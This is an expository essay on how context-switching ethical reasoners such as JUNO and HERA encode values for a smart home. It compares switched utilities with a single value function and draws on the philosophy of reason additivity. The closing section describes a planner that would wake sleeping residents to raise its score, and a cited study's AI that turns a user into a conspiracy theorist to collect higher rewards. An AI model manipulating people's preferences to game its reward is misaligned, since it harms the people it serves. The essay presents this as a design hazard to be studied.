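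The condition also depends on knowing which guards can be true together. A program that checks bare formulas can't tell that "day and night" is contradictory while "fire and night" is not. Unless someone states that day and night exclude each other, the check will reject sensible specifications. The condition doesn't cover goals, so JUNO would accept two contexts even if they add goals that no single action could achieve together.

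Dennis and colleagues leave open how to resolve a real conflict. Their general definition of a context-sensitive reasoner has it merge the candidate encodings by "some conflict resolution strategy", but they don't choose one, and they list conflicting contexts as further work. One possible strategy is to rank the contexts, as Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) do for robots that plan routes in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. JUNO's strictness does have an advantage over any automatic rule, because it reveals the clash over "awake" when somebody edits the encoding rather than during a house fire.

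### Quiet children and the games console

Dennis and colleagues tried JUNO in a scenario set in a household shortly before Christmas. The agent can turn on the lights, turn on the games console or evacuate the house. The children are quiet when they play with the console, and a parent may want quiet to watch television or wrap presents. Each of these two contexts makes the parent's activity a goal of the system and gives the children's quiet some utility. A fire makes the house dangerous and removes the small default penalty for leaving it.

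Unlike the night context above, the one in the case study has the guard "night *and awake*". When this is true, people gain utility from being able to see. Playing games is also good for the children and has no negative utility. This guard is closer to the real reason the values change, which is whether anybody is up. Under the simpler night update, the reasoner would switch off the light on someone reading at two in the morning.

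The utilitarian agent behaved sensibly. On an ordinary day it did nothing, and in the evening it turned on the lights. If the children were noisy and the parent wanted to watch television or wrap presents, it switched on the console. If there was also a fire, it evacuated the house instead.

HERA's Kantian principle, which Lindner and Bentzen set out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), uses no utilities. It applies the rule that nobody may be used merely as a means. In HERA's terms, a person is a means if the action reaches its goal through a consequence that affects that person, for better or worse. A person is an end if a goal of the action is good for that person. An action is permissible if

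$$\text{means}(p)\Rightarrow\text{end}(p)\quad\text{for every moral patient } p$$

When the parent wants to watch television, switching on the console gets the children playing, which makes them quiet, which lets the parent watch. The children are a means, because the parent reaches the goal through their playing, which affects them. They aren't also an end, because the parent watching television does nothing for them. So the Kantian agent leaves the console off, even in the evening, when playing is good for the children. When the parent wants to wrap presents, the chain of causes is the same, but in the model the wrapping is good for the children. They are now an end as well as a means, so the agent switches the console on.

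| Noisy children, no fire | Utilitarian agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent wants to watch television | console on | console off |
| Parent wants to wrap presents | console on | console on |

So a change of context can reverse a Kantian verdict by changing the goals, without changing any utility. The verdict also depends on which goals the designer lists. If the designer added "children are playing", the console would achieve a goal that is good for the children in the evening. The children would then count as an end, and the Kantian agent could switch on the console for the sake of the television, even though nothing in the house had changed.

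The Kantian agent also relies on utilities, though, because its principle can veto actions but can't rank the rest. Without utilities, it would be as likely on a quiet evening to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the principle allowed. Switching works for the veto, but much of this agent's sensible everyday behavior comes from the utilities.

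*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the household in which three ethical principles lead to different choices. In this model, playing video games is bad for the child, and the house can turn the game on, turn it on and remind the mother that her presents are still unwrapped, or do nothing. The utilitarian choice is simply to turn it on, because the mother will then watch her favourite show, which has more utility than wrapping. The Kantian choice is to turn it on with the reminder, because the wrapping will benefit the child. Under the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect to bring about a good one, the choice is to do nothing.

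Playing is bad in the earlier version but good in the later one, at least in the evening. The Kantian objection to using the console for the sake of television still applies, because being a means doesn't depend on whether the effect is good or bad. The double-effect objection no longer applies in the later version's evening, because it depends on playing being bad. A designer who changes one value in one context may therefore change the verdicts of some principles but not others.

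### The engineering case for switching

A guard and an update can be attached to almost any explicit encoding, whereas context can be folded into a single value function only if the reasoner has one. The definition of a context specification does not refer to utilities, and in the household example it works with both a table of numbers and a list of goals and effects. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) later described another smart home built in JUNO, which used the principle of double effect. For reasoners that hold their values as logical rules, Dennis and colleagues regard context as a minor problem, because such a rule can begin with "if it is night". A team that wants to compare several moral theories, as the HERA team did, can use one switching mechanism for all of them.

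Switching also keeps the values in a form that people can inspect. The night update above is three lines long, and someone with no interest in the rest of the model can read it and object. Dennis and colleagues expect users to make changes while the system is in use, for instance when parents change their minds about screen time. The family can test changes to lights or games by trying them out. Trial and error is not good enough where safety is at stake, and users can't be left to decide everything, since laws and other people's interests also constrain what the house may do. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove that both agents always evacuate in a fire.

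It is less clear how much readability achieves. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a talk on this work, Dennis described the idea that stakeholders can "sign off" an encoding as capturing their values. Dennis and Fisher later argued that signing off isn't enough, after a house with a simple-looking model did not evacuate its occupants in a fire. People can understand every line of an encoding and still miss what the lines imply together. Partial updates add to the difficulty, because the complete set of values for a context such as a winter night with a fire appears nowhere in the text. Dennis and colleagues also point out that the same technique could encode context-dependent *unethical* behaviour, though they believe that clear encodings make this harder to get away with.

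Switching probably appeals to engineers mainly because it requires so little understanding of the context. JUNO needs only a true-or-false answer to "is it night?", which a clock can supply, whereas a program without contexts would need to track what everyone in the house was doing. The computation is also light. Checking a guard takes time proportional to its length, JUNO evaluates each context only once per cycle, and building the HERA model takes polynomial time, with the slowest part growing with the cube of the number of actions and consequences.

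The drawback is that "night" only stands in for the reasons that make darkness harmless, and it gives the wrong result whenever the two don't coincide, as when someone is reading at two in the morning. The designer can refine the guard, but each refinement requires another fact that the house can detect. In a talk, Dennis listed two of these difficulties among the open questions, namely getting the information needed to begin ethical reasoning and the labour of writing the knowledge down. JUNO also only partly answers Nallur's complaint that a HERA agent can't revise its causal graph in a new context. JUNO can add new values, goals and facts, but the mechanisms stay the same in every context, and somebody must have foreseen the context and written its guard.

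These drawbacks seem acceptable for a house with a few recognisable contexts and a small set of values. They grow with the number of overlapping contexts, because each new update has to agree with every other update that can apply at the same time. Twenty contexts make 190 pairs to check. A program can check the pairs, but it can't decide what value to give being awake when two updates disagree.

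### What became of JUNO

There is little sign that anyone outside the original group has built on JUNO. The MCAPL Project, which distributes the group's tools for programming and verifying agents, still includes JUNO as the "Context Sensitive version of the HERA system", and Dennis and Fisher used JUNO in 2024. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites the JUNO paper. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that most approaches in the wider field still build in their rules, priorities or ethical theories at design time, implicitly assuming that people's expectations are stable and foreseeable.

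Dennis later co-wrote *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), which takes a different direction. It discusses Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery, with a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. JUNO cannot represent the 60% chance because its mechanisms are either true or false. It also judges one action at a time, while Hal may face the same choice again an hour later. Kolker and colleagues list JUNO among the approaches that assume outcomes are certain. They instead use a ranking of moral theories and plan over sequences of actions whose results are uncertain. Their model does not include changing contexts, which JUNO was designed to handle.

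Similar patterns appear in other research that doesn't cite JUNO, including work by Rustagi and colleagues and *Accounting for Context*, which adjusts the weight of whole ethical theories. The most similar is *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for robots. Like JUNO, the system has a default and guarded exceptions, but its exceptions change what the robot must do and don't involve utilities. For example, an assistive robot opens the curtains when asked. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, it gives a warning and opens them anyway. The rules have a fixed order, so the later exception overrides the earlier one. In JUNO, two such exceptions would clash, and the designer would have to rewrite a guard.

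## Writing the context into one value function

JUNO replaces some of its utilities at nightfall. A fixed table of utilities can produce the same totals if it includes a few extra consequences. The derivation below is short and uses only HERA's own modelling language, but it isn't a published theorem.

### From switched utilities to one table

A utility in HERA can't carry a condition, but a mechanism can, so the designer can define a new consequence that includes the condition. Write *u*(*c*) for the default utility of a consequence *c*, and $u_G(c)$ for its utility when the guard *G* is true. For every *c* whose utility changes under *G*, the designer adds the consequence "*c* and *G*" and gives it the difference:

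$$u(c\wedge G)=u_G(c)-u(c)$$

The default utility of *c* itself stays in force all the time.

To see that the totals match, take any option in any situation. If *G* is false, none of the added consequences occurs, and both encodings give the default total. If *G* is true, "*c* and *G*" occurs exactly when *c* does. When neither occurs, both encodings contribute 0. When they do occur, together they contribute

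$$u(c)+\bigl[u_G(c)-u(c)\bigr]=u_G(c)$$

which is the switched utility. Consequences that the guard doesn't affect contribute the same amount in both encodings. Every option therefore has the same total either way. Any rule that looks only at totals will permit the same actions, whether it compares options with one another, as HERA does, or compares one total with 0, as the energy saver does.

For the light, poor visibility is worth −10 by default and 0 at night, so the added consequence is worth 0 − (−10) = 10:

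```
poor_visibility          := switch_off and not day
poor_visibility_at_night := poor_visibility and night

u(lights_off) = 1
u(poor_visibility) = -10
u(poor_visibility_at_night) = 10
```

Switching off the light has a total utility of 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening and 1 − 10 + 10 = 1 at night. By day, switching it off doesn't cause poor visibility, so the total is 1. The utility of 10 makes a difference here because "poor visibility at night" occurs only if the light goes off. It made no difference when it was assigned to "night" itself.

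The guard has to describe the situation *before* the action, because JUNO checks its guards first and acts afterwards. If a context's guard is "everyone is asleep" and the action is ringing a bell, a mechanism that checked the guard after the bell rang would apply the wrong utilities. The model therefore needs a background fact such as "asleep beforehand". If the encoding also gives utilities to absences, as the trolley model did when it counted a death that didn't happen as +1, the designer must add "no *c*, and *G*" in the same way.

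The facts that JUNO's updates add don't require new utilities. For example, Dennis and colleagues describe a mechanism by which people can see when it is day or when the lights are on, and this does the same job as the day update.

Research on automated planning contains a close precedent. A soft goal adds utility to a plan that achieves it, but a plan may skip it. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Keyder and Geffner (2014) showed how to turn any problem with soft goals into an ordinary problem of finding the lowest-cost plan. At the end of the plan, the planner must either "collect" each soft goal at no cost, if the plan achieved it, or "forgo" it at a cost equal to its utility. The lowest-cost plan is then the one with the highest utility. They handle a utility that depends on a combination of facts as above, by adding a new variable that stands for the combination.

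In their tests, such a translation sped up planning. An ordinary planner solved 78 of the 180 competition problems in translated form, while the best planner built for soft goals solved 71 of the originals. Extra variables therefore need not slow a program down, though this doesn't show that HERA would run faster on a translated table.

### When guards overlap

If two guards can be true together, the designer can't simply add both differences. Suppose nobody needs to see at night or when the house is empty. Each context changes the value of poor visibility from −10 to 0, so the designer might add a consequence worth 10 for each. In an empty house at night, poor visibility would then contribute −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, which makes it a benefit. The designer can avoid this by adding a single consequence, "poor visibility, and it is night or the house is empty", worth 10.

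This works for any set of updates that passes JUNO's consistency check. For each consequence, the designer groups the guards that give it the same new value, joins them with "or", and adds one consequence for the group. The check ensures that guards from different groups are never true together, so at most one difference applies at a time.

A single table can also handle updates that fail the check. In the earlier example, being awake was worth −1 at night and 5 in a fire. Suppose the default is 0 and the designer decides that being awake should be worth 5 in a fire at night. The table then needs three entries: −1 for "awake at night", 5 for "awake in a fire", and 1 for "awake in a fire at night". When all three apply, they add up to 5. The third entry is the difference between the intended value and the sum of the other two.

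So a specific context can override a more general one here, which JUNO doesn't allow. But if someone forgets the correction, no error message appears. Without the last entry, being awake in a fire at night is worth 4, a number that nobody chose. That error is harmless in this case, but with other numbers it could reverse a verdict.

### Reasoners that look at more than the total

The proof covers only rules that depend on totals. A reasoner that applies the principle of double effect must also check whether a bad effect produces the good one. Suppose a parent turns off the light at night because the dark helps a child fall asleep. Under switching, darkness is worth 0 at night, so there is no bad effect. In the single table, "poor visibility" is still worth −10 at night, and the +10 that cancels it belongs to a different consequence. A reasoner that treats every negative utility as a bad effect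 would forbid turning off the light, even though the total is correct.

HERA's Kantian principle has a similar problem with its record of what is good or bad for each person. Suppose playing games is good for the children by default but bad for them on school nights. Adding an entry for "playing on a school night" as bad doesn't remove the original entry for playing as good. If playing is one of the system's goals, the children still count as an end of the action on a school night, because the original entry still lists that goal as good for them.

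The designer can avoid the wrong signs by splitting the consequence instead of correcting it. "Poor visibility at night" gets 0, "poor visibility at other times" gets −10, and plain "poor visibility" gets no utility. The totals are the same as before, and no entry is bad in a context where it should be neutral.

Even this may not be enough, because both principles also depend on what caused what. The child falls asleep because the room is dark, but in the model "poor visibility at night" has no effects of its own, so a reasoner tracing the chain from the action to the child's sleep would miss it. To use these principles with a single encoding, the designer therefore has to change the causal model as well as the values, rewriting the mechanism for the child's sleep so that it depends on the two new consequences.

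### Naming what mattered all along

The +10 gives the right totals, but it is a strange thing to find in a statement of values. A resident who asked why the light had gone off would learn that darkness is bad and that darkness at night is also good, by exactly the same amount. Presumably nobody believes this. What people mind is being unable to see when they are up, and the table can contain that directly:

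```
someone_awake_cannot_see := poor_visibility and someone_awake

u(lights_off) = 1
u(someone_awake_cannot_see) = -10
```

This version isn't equivalent to switching on the guard "night", since it gives different verdicts whenever being awake and the time of day come apart:

| Switching the light off | Guard "night" | "Someone awake cannot see" |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, people up | −9, leave on | −9, leave on |
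| Night, everyone asleep | 1, switch off | 1, switch off |
| Night, someone reading | 1, switch off | −9, leave on |
| Evening, everyone asleep early | −9, leave on | 1, switch off |

The new verdicts in the last two rows are better, and the designer didn't have to foresee those cases because the reason they wrote down also covers them. The explanation is also simpler: the light stays on because someone is using it. However, this approach needs a sensor that can tell whether anyone is awake.

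The philosopher Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, recommends this kind of rewriting as a general policy. He concludes that when values don't add up, we haven't yet identified everything that matters. For example, he likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once, so the value of the whole seems not to be the sum of the values of its parts. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus, which he can't do when he combines them. Similarly, Kant supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one. Schwarz suggests that another value is involved here, which is people getting what they deserve.

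He offers a test for this, called separability. Replacing one component of an outcome with another should change the overall value in the same direction, whatever the other components are. Replacing unhappiness with happiness fails the test in Kant's case, because it makes the outcome better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. In the light example, replacing a dark room with a lit one also fails, until we distinguish darkness that bothers someone from darkness that doesn't.

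Separability guarantees that suitable numbers exist, given some technical assumptions. One assumption is roughly that there are no gaps, so that adjusting one component can match any value in between. Schwarz acknowledges that this assumption may fail. A short list of yes-or-no consequences has many gaps, so the designer of a utility table can't rely on this guarantee and has to check that suitable numbers exist.

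Writing the context into one value function risks becoming too easy. Schwarz's *On Brown on the composition of value* discusses a result by Campbell Brown that makes any values additive by giving a value to each proposition of the form "this particular outcome is not the case". Suppose there are just three outcomes: a dark evening worth −9, a dark night worth 1 and a lit room worth 0. Let "it isn't a dark evening" be worth 5, "it isn't a dark night" −5, and "the room isn't lit" −4. In a dark evening the last two are true, and they add up to −9. In a dark night the total is 5 − 4 = 1, and in a lit room it is 5 − 5 = 0.

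The sums are right, but nobody could say why the absence of a lit room should be worth −4. Brown accepts this because he thinks only the values of complete outcomes matter for what we should do. Schwarz replies that we also judge individual pros and cons, and that a theory of value should account for those judgements. This matters in practice for an ethical reasoner because the people who approve its table need each entry to make sense on its own, even though the program uses only the totals.

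### Do moral considerations have fixed weights?

Using a table of this kind means assuming that each entry contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. Philosophers have disputed this assumption for decades. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a common way of arguing from pairs of cases. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin, while Jones, who meant to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that this argument relies on the assumption that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in *every* pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That assumption in turn relies on an act's moral status being a sum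 of separate contributions.

Someone could easily make the same mistake about the light by comparing a dark house with a lit one at three in the morning. They would find that visibility made no difference and might conclude that it never matters. In the table with the +10, this comparison changes two entries that cancel out, so it doesn't show the weight of either one.

Dancy goes further. He holds that a feature's moral weight can depend on its context, a view known as holism about reasons. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it. Dancy also denies that reasons always combine by simple addition, and he complains that weighing them on a scale treats them like butter, which weighs the same whatever else is in the pan.

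Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that Dancy and his allies can't consistently hold all their views about reasons. As Berker reads them, they claim both that context can change whether a reason counts for or against an action and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine. It then becomes unclear what it means to call a feature a reason for an action. It can't mean that the feature would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant, because the feature might behave differently on its own. It also can't mean that removing the feature would make the action less right, because removing it might change the force of everything else. Perhaps it means that the feature raises the total, but that makes sense only if the combining rule lets reasons in favour raise the total, and not every rule does. If the total were $r_1^2+r_2$, a reason against the action with a strength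 of $r_1=-3$ would *add* 9.

Berker argues against the combination of the two claims, and holism on its own survives the argument. Holism is also the only part that a programmer could implement, since a program's combining rule is a finite piece of code. Berker notes in a footnote that a rule that adds two numbers if both are even and multiplies them otherwise is mathematically one function, even though it looks like two. Likewise, a reasoner that uses one table by day and another by night computes one function from situations and options to totals.

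*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) defends both holism and addition. Each consideration has a default weight, which the context turns into an "embedded" weight, the weight it has in the case at hand. Some facts switch a consideration off, as coercion may do to a promise, while others switch it on, strengthen it or weaken it. The embedded weights then go on the scale and are added. Tucker points out that physical weight works this way too, because an object weighs less in space than on Earth, but the weights of several objects still add up in either place. JUNO follows a very similar procedure, starting from default utilities, updating them and then adding them.

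Holism can even reconcile addition with apparent counterexamples. Suppose that helping Bert alone has a weight of 10, and so does helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a weight of 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit weakens the other, so that each weighs 9 when they occur together. A table of fixed weights would reach the same total by assigning 10 to each benefit and −2 to "both benefit", but this seems to imply that there is something bad about helping two people.

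Tucker compares two explanations of why it seems permissible for a man to save his wife instead of two strangers. On the first, the marriage makes her wellbeing count for more. On the second, her wellbeing counts the same as anyone's, but the marriage is also worth saving. The man might then reason that he should save the strangers if he were losing only his wife, but that he would be losing his marriage as well. Tucker finds this reasoning comically awkward, and most readers will probably agree. But the mechanical translation follows the second explanation, adding an entry for the marriage to the entry for the wife, so a single table is not always the more natural encoding. The light example was best explained by a consequence missing from the original table, whereas the marriage seems to change how much one consequence matters.

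Dalia Drai objects that a holist could escape any counterexample by inventing the right defaults and modifiers. Tucker replies that these defaults and modifiers have to apply systematically. If marriage strengthens a reason in one case, it should do so across a wide range of similar cases, and an invented modifier will soon produce implausible verdicts. A designer can test an added consequence in the same way.

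Tucker also insists on counting everything only once. Causing pain and causing severe pain are both reasons not to shoot someone, but the severe pain already includes the pain. Counting both would be like weighing a phone and then adding the weight of its processor. "Poor visibility" and "poor visibility at night" overlap in the same way, so the translation gives the added consequence only the difference between the two values.

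### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives the most precise argument against adding up reasons. A witness may have seen one or both of two defendants enter a bank. If asked whether both went in, the witness ought to say yes only after seeing both. If asked whether at least one did, seeing either is enough. In Keeling's model, each factor $x_i$ is 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and has a fixed weight $w_i$. One ought to act if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 0.

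When the witness saw only one defendant, the sum is $w_1-w_2$ or $w_2-w_1$, depending on which defendant it was. For "both", neither sum may pass the threshold, and for "at least one", each sum must pass it. Since each sum is the negative of the other, either requirement can be met only if the weights are equal, which makes both sums exactly 0. The model then handles only "at least one" if a sum of 0 is enough to act, and only "both" if the sum has to be above 0, so no choice of weights and threshold works for the two questions together.

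Counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 doesn't help much. If the total must be strictly above 0, "both" would require each weight to be 0 or less and their sum to be positive, which is impossible.

HERA can avoid this problem by giving the action itself a utility. Let each sighting count 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let saying nothing total 0. If saying yes has a utility of −1.5, one sighting gives a total of −0.5 and two give 0.5, which is right for "both". If it has a utility of −0.5, one sighting is enough. Keeling considers such a constant and objects that it acts as an extra reason that plays no obvious part in our deliberation. The constant must also differ between the two questions, and that difference needs an explanation. In the energy saver, the 1 for having the light off is a similar constant, but it has an ordinary meaning because lights use electricity.

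A more natural answer is that the witness cares about telling the truth, and that what counts as true depends on the question. A mechanism can work out which answer is true, leaving one utility for giving it. Keeling anticipates this reply and offers cases in which the basic reasons seem to combine differently, with both needed in one case and either sufficient in another. A witness should testify against a political defendant only if doing so is both honest and just. A student who knows that an examiner has swapped two grades should tell the friend who lost out because doing so would be honest and just, and either reason would be enough. He admits that one could quibble with such cases.

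Even if they succeed, a utility table can include "honest and just" as a consequence with its own value, though separate weights for honesty and justice would not be enough. Keeling's result is therefore evidence against the view that moral reasons contribute separately, but it doesn't limit what a table can express once combinations are allowed as entries. The remaining question is how many combinations the designer will have to write down.

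### The cost of writing everything down

Suppose ten yes-or-no features matter. If each contributes independently, the designer needs 10 weights. If any two can also interact, the designer needs another 45 weights, one for each pair, for a total of 55. If they can all interact, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations may have its own value. With twenty features, the three totals are 20, 210 and 1,048,576.

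Putting the context into the table doesn't cause this growth, because the translation adds at most one number for each utility that an update overrides. The single table is therefore about as long as the default model and its updates together. Switching doesn't avoid the growth either. If the right value depends on every combination, somebody has to specify it for every combination, whether as table entries or as guarded updates.

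In practice, most features probably interact with only a few others. Whether anyone is awake affects the value of being able to see, but not the value of electricity. A *generalized additive utility* takes advantage of this by splitting the features into groups, which may overlap, and adding up one value for each group:

$$U(x)=\sum_k u_k(x_{Z_k})$$

Here $x_{Z_k}$ stands for the features in group $Z_k$. The energy saver needs two groups. One contains only "light off". The other contains "poor visibility" and "someone awake", and is worth −10 when both are true and 0 otherwise. If ten features were arranged in a row and interacted only within runs of three consecutive features, 35 weights would cover each individual feature, pair and triple that could matter.

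Computer scientists express the same idea with weighted formulas. Each formula describes a combination of features, such as *c ∧ G* in the translation, and its weight counts toward the total when the formula is true. *On the Complexity of Optimization Problems based on Compiled NNF Representations* (2014) distinguishes forms that use single features, pairs and larger combinations. It cites Rosenberg's 1975 proof that an efficient procedure can rewrite any sum over larger combinations as a sum over pairs without changing which options are best. That may help the software, but the designer still has to decide what the larger combinations are worth.

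A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, represents preferences without numbers. For each feature, the designer lists the other features that affect which value of it is preferred, and states which value is better in each case, other things being equal. For the light, the relevant features are whether someone is awake and whether it is dark outside. If both are true, on is better than off. In the other three cases, off is better. People may find it easier to agree on such statements than on a figure like −10.

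However, a CP-net's preferences hold only "other things being equal", so the network directly compares only outcomes that differ in a single feature. If turning on the light would also wake a baby, the two outcomes differ in two features, and the network may not rank them. A utility table would rank them, because it contains the size of each loss.

CP-nets can also be bulky. Suppose a house should turn off its main light only if all ten rooms are empty. Eleven statements are enough to express this, ten of the form "if this room is occupied, on is better" and one for the case in which every room is empty. But a CP-net lists every combination of the features that affect a preference, so it needs 1,024 rows. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021), which compares languages for conditional preferences, uses an example with this structure to show that some preferences take longer to write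 as CP-nets.

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) outlines a simpler layout, a matrix with a row for each moral objective, such as avoiding harm to pedestrians, and a column for each contextual factor, such as bad weather. Each entry combines how relevant the objective is under that factor with the probability of giving it priority there. Five objectives and ten factors need only 50 entries, and a reader can see how an objective's weight varies with context by looking along its row.

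The matrix is small because it leaves out combinations of factors. In the accompanying formula for expected utility, the probabilities of the factors add up to 1, as though exactly one factor could hold at a time. But a patient could easily be in critical condition and also have a history of heart disease, two of the examples that Upreti and colleagues give. The formula would take a weighted average of the two columns, which may be a poor guide if the two conditions together call for something that neither calls for alone. A designer could add a column for both conditions together, but ten factors that can occur in any combination would again need 1,024 columns.

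## Where switching and a single function give different answers

Multiplying every utility in one context by the same positive number does not change any utilitarian verdict in that context. If the evening total for switching off the light goes from −9 to −0.9, it is still below the 0 for leaving the light on. A designer who writes a complete table for each context can therefore use a different unit in each table. Switching never needs a common scale, meaning a shared unit and zero point that make utilities from different contexts comparable.

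A single value function puts dark evenings and dark nights on one scale, so a program can compare their values. Translating the switched utilities into one table keeps every total the same, but it also lets a program compare numbers that nobody meant to compare. These comparisons make no difference while the reasoner knows its context, acts within it and considers nothing beyond it, but they matter when the context is uncertain, when an action changes the context, or when a plan runs through several contexts.

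### When the reasoner isn't sure of the context

Suppose the clock is unreliable, and the energy saver is 60% confident that it is night and 40% confident that it is evening. The usual method is to multiply each total by its probability and add the results. Switching off the light totals 1 at night and −9 in the evening, so it scores

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times(-9)=-3$$

Leaving the light on scores 0, so it stays on. If we divide all the evening utilities by ten, switching off scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = 0.24, so the light goes off. The two versions lead to the same choice whenever the reasoner knows the hour, but they differ here because it is unsure of the hour.

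More generally, suppose the designer multiplies the evening utilities by *k*, and the reasoner's confidence that it is night is *p*. The light goes off if *p* − (1 − *p*) × 9*k* is above 0, which means

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>9k$$

With the original utilities, *k* is 1 and the reasoner must be more than 90% confident that it is night. With the smaller utilities, *k* is 0.1 and about 47% is enough.

JUNO never does this calculation, because its guards are either true or false. But some rule has to turn an uncertain reading into "night" or "not night", and that rule implies a common scale. Suppose the rule is to assume it is night whenever that is more likely than not. The threshold for *p* is then 0.5, which corresponds to a *k* of 1/9. The house treats sitting in the dark in the evening as only 1 point worse than having light, the same amount it gains by saving electricity at night. A designer who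 meant the −9 would need to set the threshold at 0.9.

Only the unit matters in this case. Adding 100 to the evening totals of both options would raise both expected scores by 40, so the better option would stay the same.

### Why choices alone don't reveal the scale

What economists call the problem of state-dependent utility makes it hard for the designer to learn *k* by watching what the residents do when they aren't sure of the time. A "state" is one way the world might turn out to be, and utility is state-dependent if the same thing is worth different amounts in different states, as poor visibility is in the evening and at night.

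Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that choices don't separate probability from utility. Let *p* now stand for a person's probabilities for the states $s_i$, let *u* be their utility function, and let $f(s_i)$ be what option *f* yields in state $s_i$. Take any other probabilities *q* that give every state some chance. Then

$$\sum_i p(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))=\sum_i q(s_i)\left[\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,u(f(s_i))\right]$$

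The right-hand side has different probabilities, but its utilities vary with the state to compensate. Each option has the same expected utility on both sides, so both sides predict the same choices.

For instance, suppose someone never minds whether they get one prize if a certain event happens and another if it doesn't, or the other way round. They seem to think that the event has a probability of 1/2. But as Baccelli shows, they might instead think that its probability is 1/3 and value every prize twice as much if the event happens. Similarly, a resident who thinks it is 40% likely to be evening, and has the original evening utilities, chooses exactly like one who thinks it is 87% likely but whose evening utilities are a tenth as large. An observer who doesn't know what the residents believe can't tell from their choices which utilities they have.

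Baccelli finds partial solutions. If people can influence which state occurs, their choices may identify both their probabilities and their utilities, though only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on which option the person chose. Some theories of choice that depart from expected utility allow a similar identification even when people can't influence the state. The problem remains for ordinary expected utility with fixed probabilities.

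These results concern what an observer can learn from choices alone, but a designer can also ask people directly. Pettigrew describes the standard way of measuring utility in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a book about decisions that may change what a person values. The method is to find the gamble between a person's best and worst outcomes that they consider exactly as good as getting some third outcome for certain. The designer could similarly ask the residents how sure the house should be that it is night before it switches off the light. If they say 90%, then 9*k* is 9 and the original utilities were on a common scale. This works because the question makes the probability explicit, so the designer doesn't have to infer it, but the answer is only as reliable as the residents' understanding of percentages.

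### When the action changes the context

Suppose the guard for JUNO's night utilities is "it is night and everyone is asleep", and the house is considering turning on a bright light that would wake everybody. The night utilities apply before the light goes on. Under them, the light loses 1 for the electricity and 1 for waking people, so it scores −2, against 0 for leaving the house dark. Once people are awake, the guard is false and the default utilities apply. Under those, being able to see is worth 10, so the light scores 10 − 1 = 9.

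JUNO checks its guards before it acts, so it would leave the sleepers alone. That is surely the right decision, but the order of steps in a program isn't a moral reason for it. One could argue instead that JUNO should use the values the residents will have when they experience the light, since they will be awake by then.

In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices, Pettigrew discusses a similar difficulty with asking people afterwards whether a nudge was legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had objected that if a nudge changes someone's values, that person may approve of it only because their values have changed. The woken residents would rather have the light on than sit in the dark, which is a good reason to leave it on now but no evidence that waking them was a good idea.

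A designer who did decide to use the later values would also need the two tables to share a zero as well as a unit, because the 9 comes from the default table and the 0 from the night table. Suppose the designer had written the default table with −10 for being unable to see, instead of +10 for being able to. In the evening, having the lights on would score −1 and having them off −10. The difference is still 9, so every evening decision stays the same. But the light that wakes the sleepers now scores −1 by the default utilities, which is worse than the night table's 0, so the house lets them sleep instead of waking them.

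Pettigrew proves the corresponding point about people. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She knows that police work would probably make her value conformity more. Pettigrew proposes that she choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If the same selves existed whatever she chose, adding a constant to one self's utilities would add the same amount to every option, and the zero point of that self's utilities wouldn't matter. But the police officer exists only if she takes that job, so adding a constant to the police officer's utilities raises only that option.

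### Incentives to steer the context

A reasoner that plans ahead has more opportunity to exploit an accidental zero. Suppose the house makes a decision every ten minutes and adds up the scores over an hour, using whichever utilities apply at the time. Waking everyone scores −2 in the first ten minutes. The residents are then awake with the lights on, which scores 9 in each of the five remaining periods, for a total of 43. Letting them sleep scores 0. JUNO considers only one action at a time, so it has no incentive to wake them, but a planner using the same utilities would do so every night. If being unable to see scored −10, instead of seeing scoring +10, the plan would score −2 − 5 = −7, which is worse than letting them sleep.

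In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general. They describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change θ. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives this a reward of −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he gives it 100. If the system adds up rewards as Bob experiences them, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Over three or more steps, its best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

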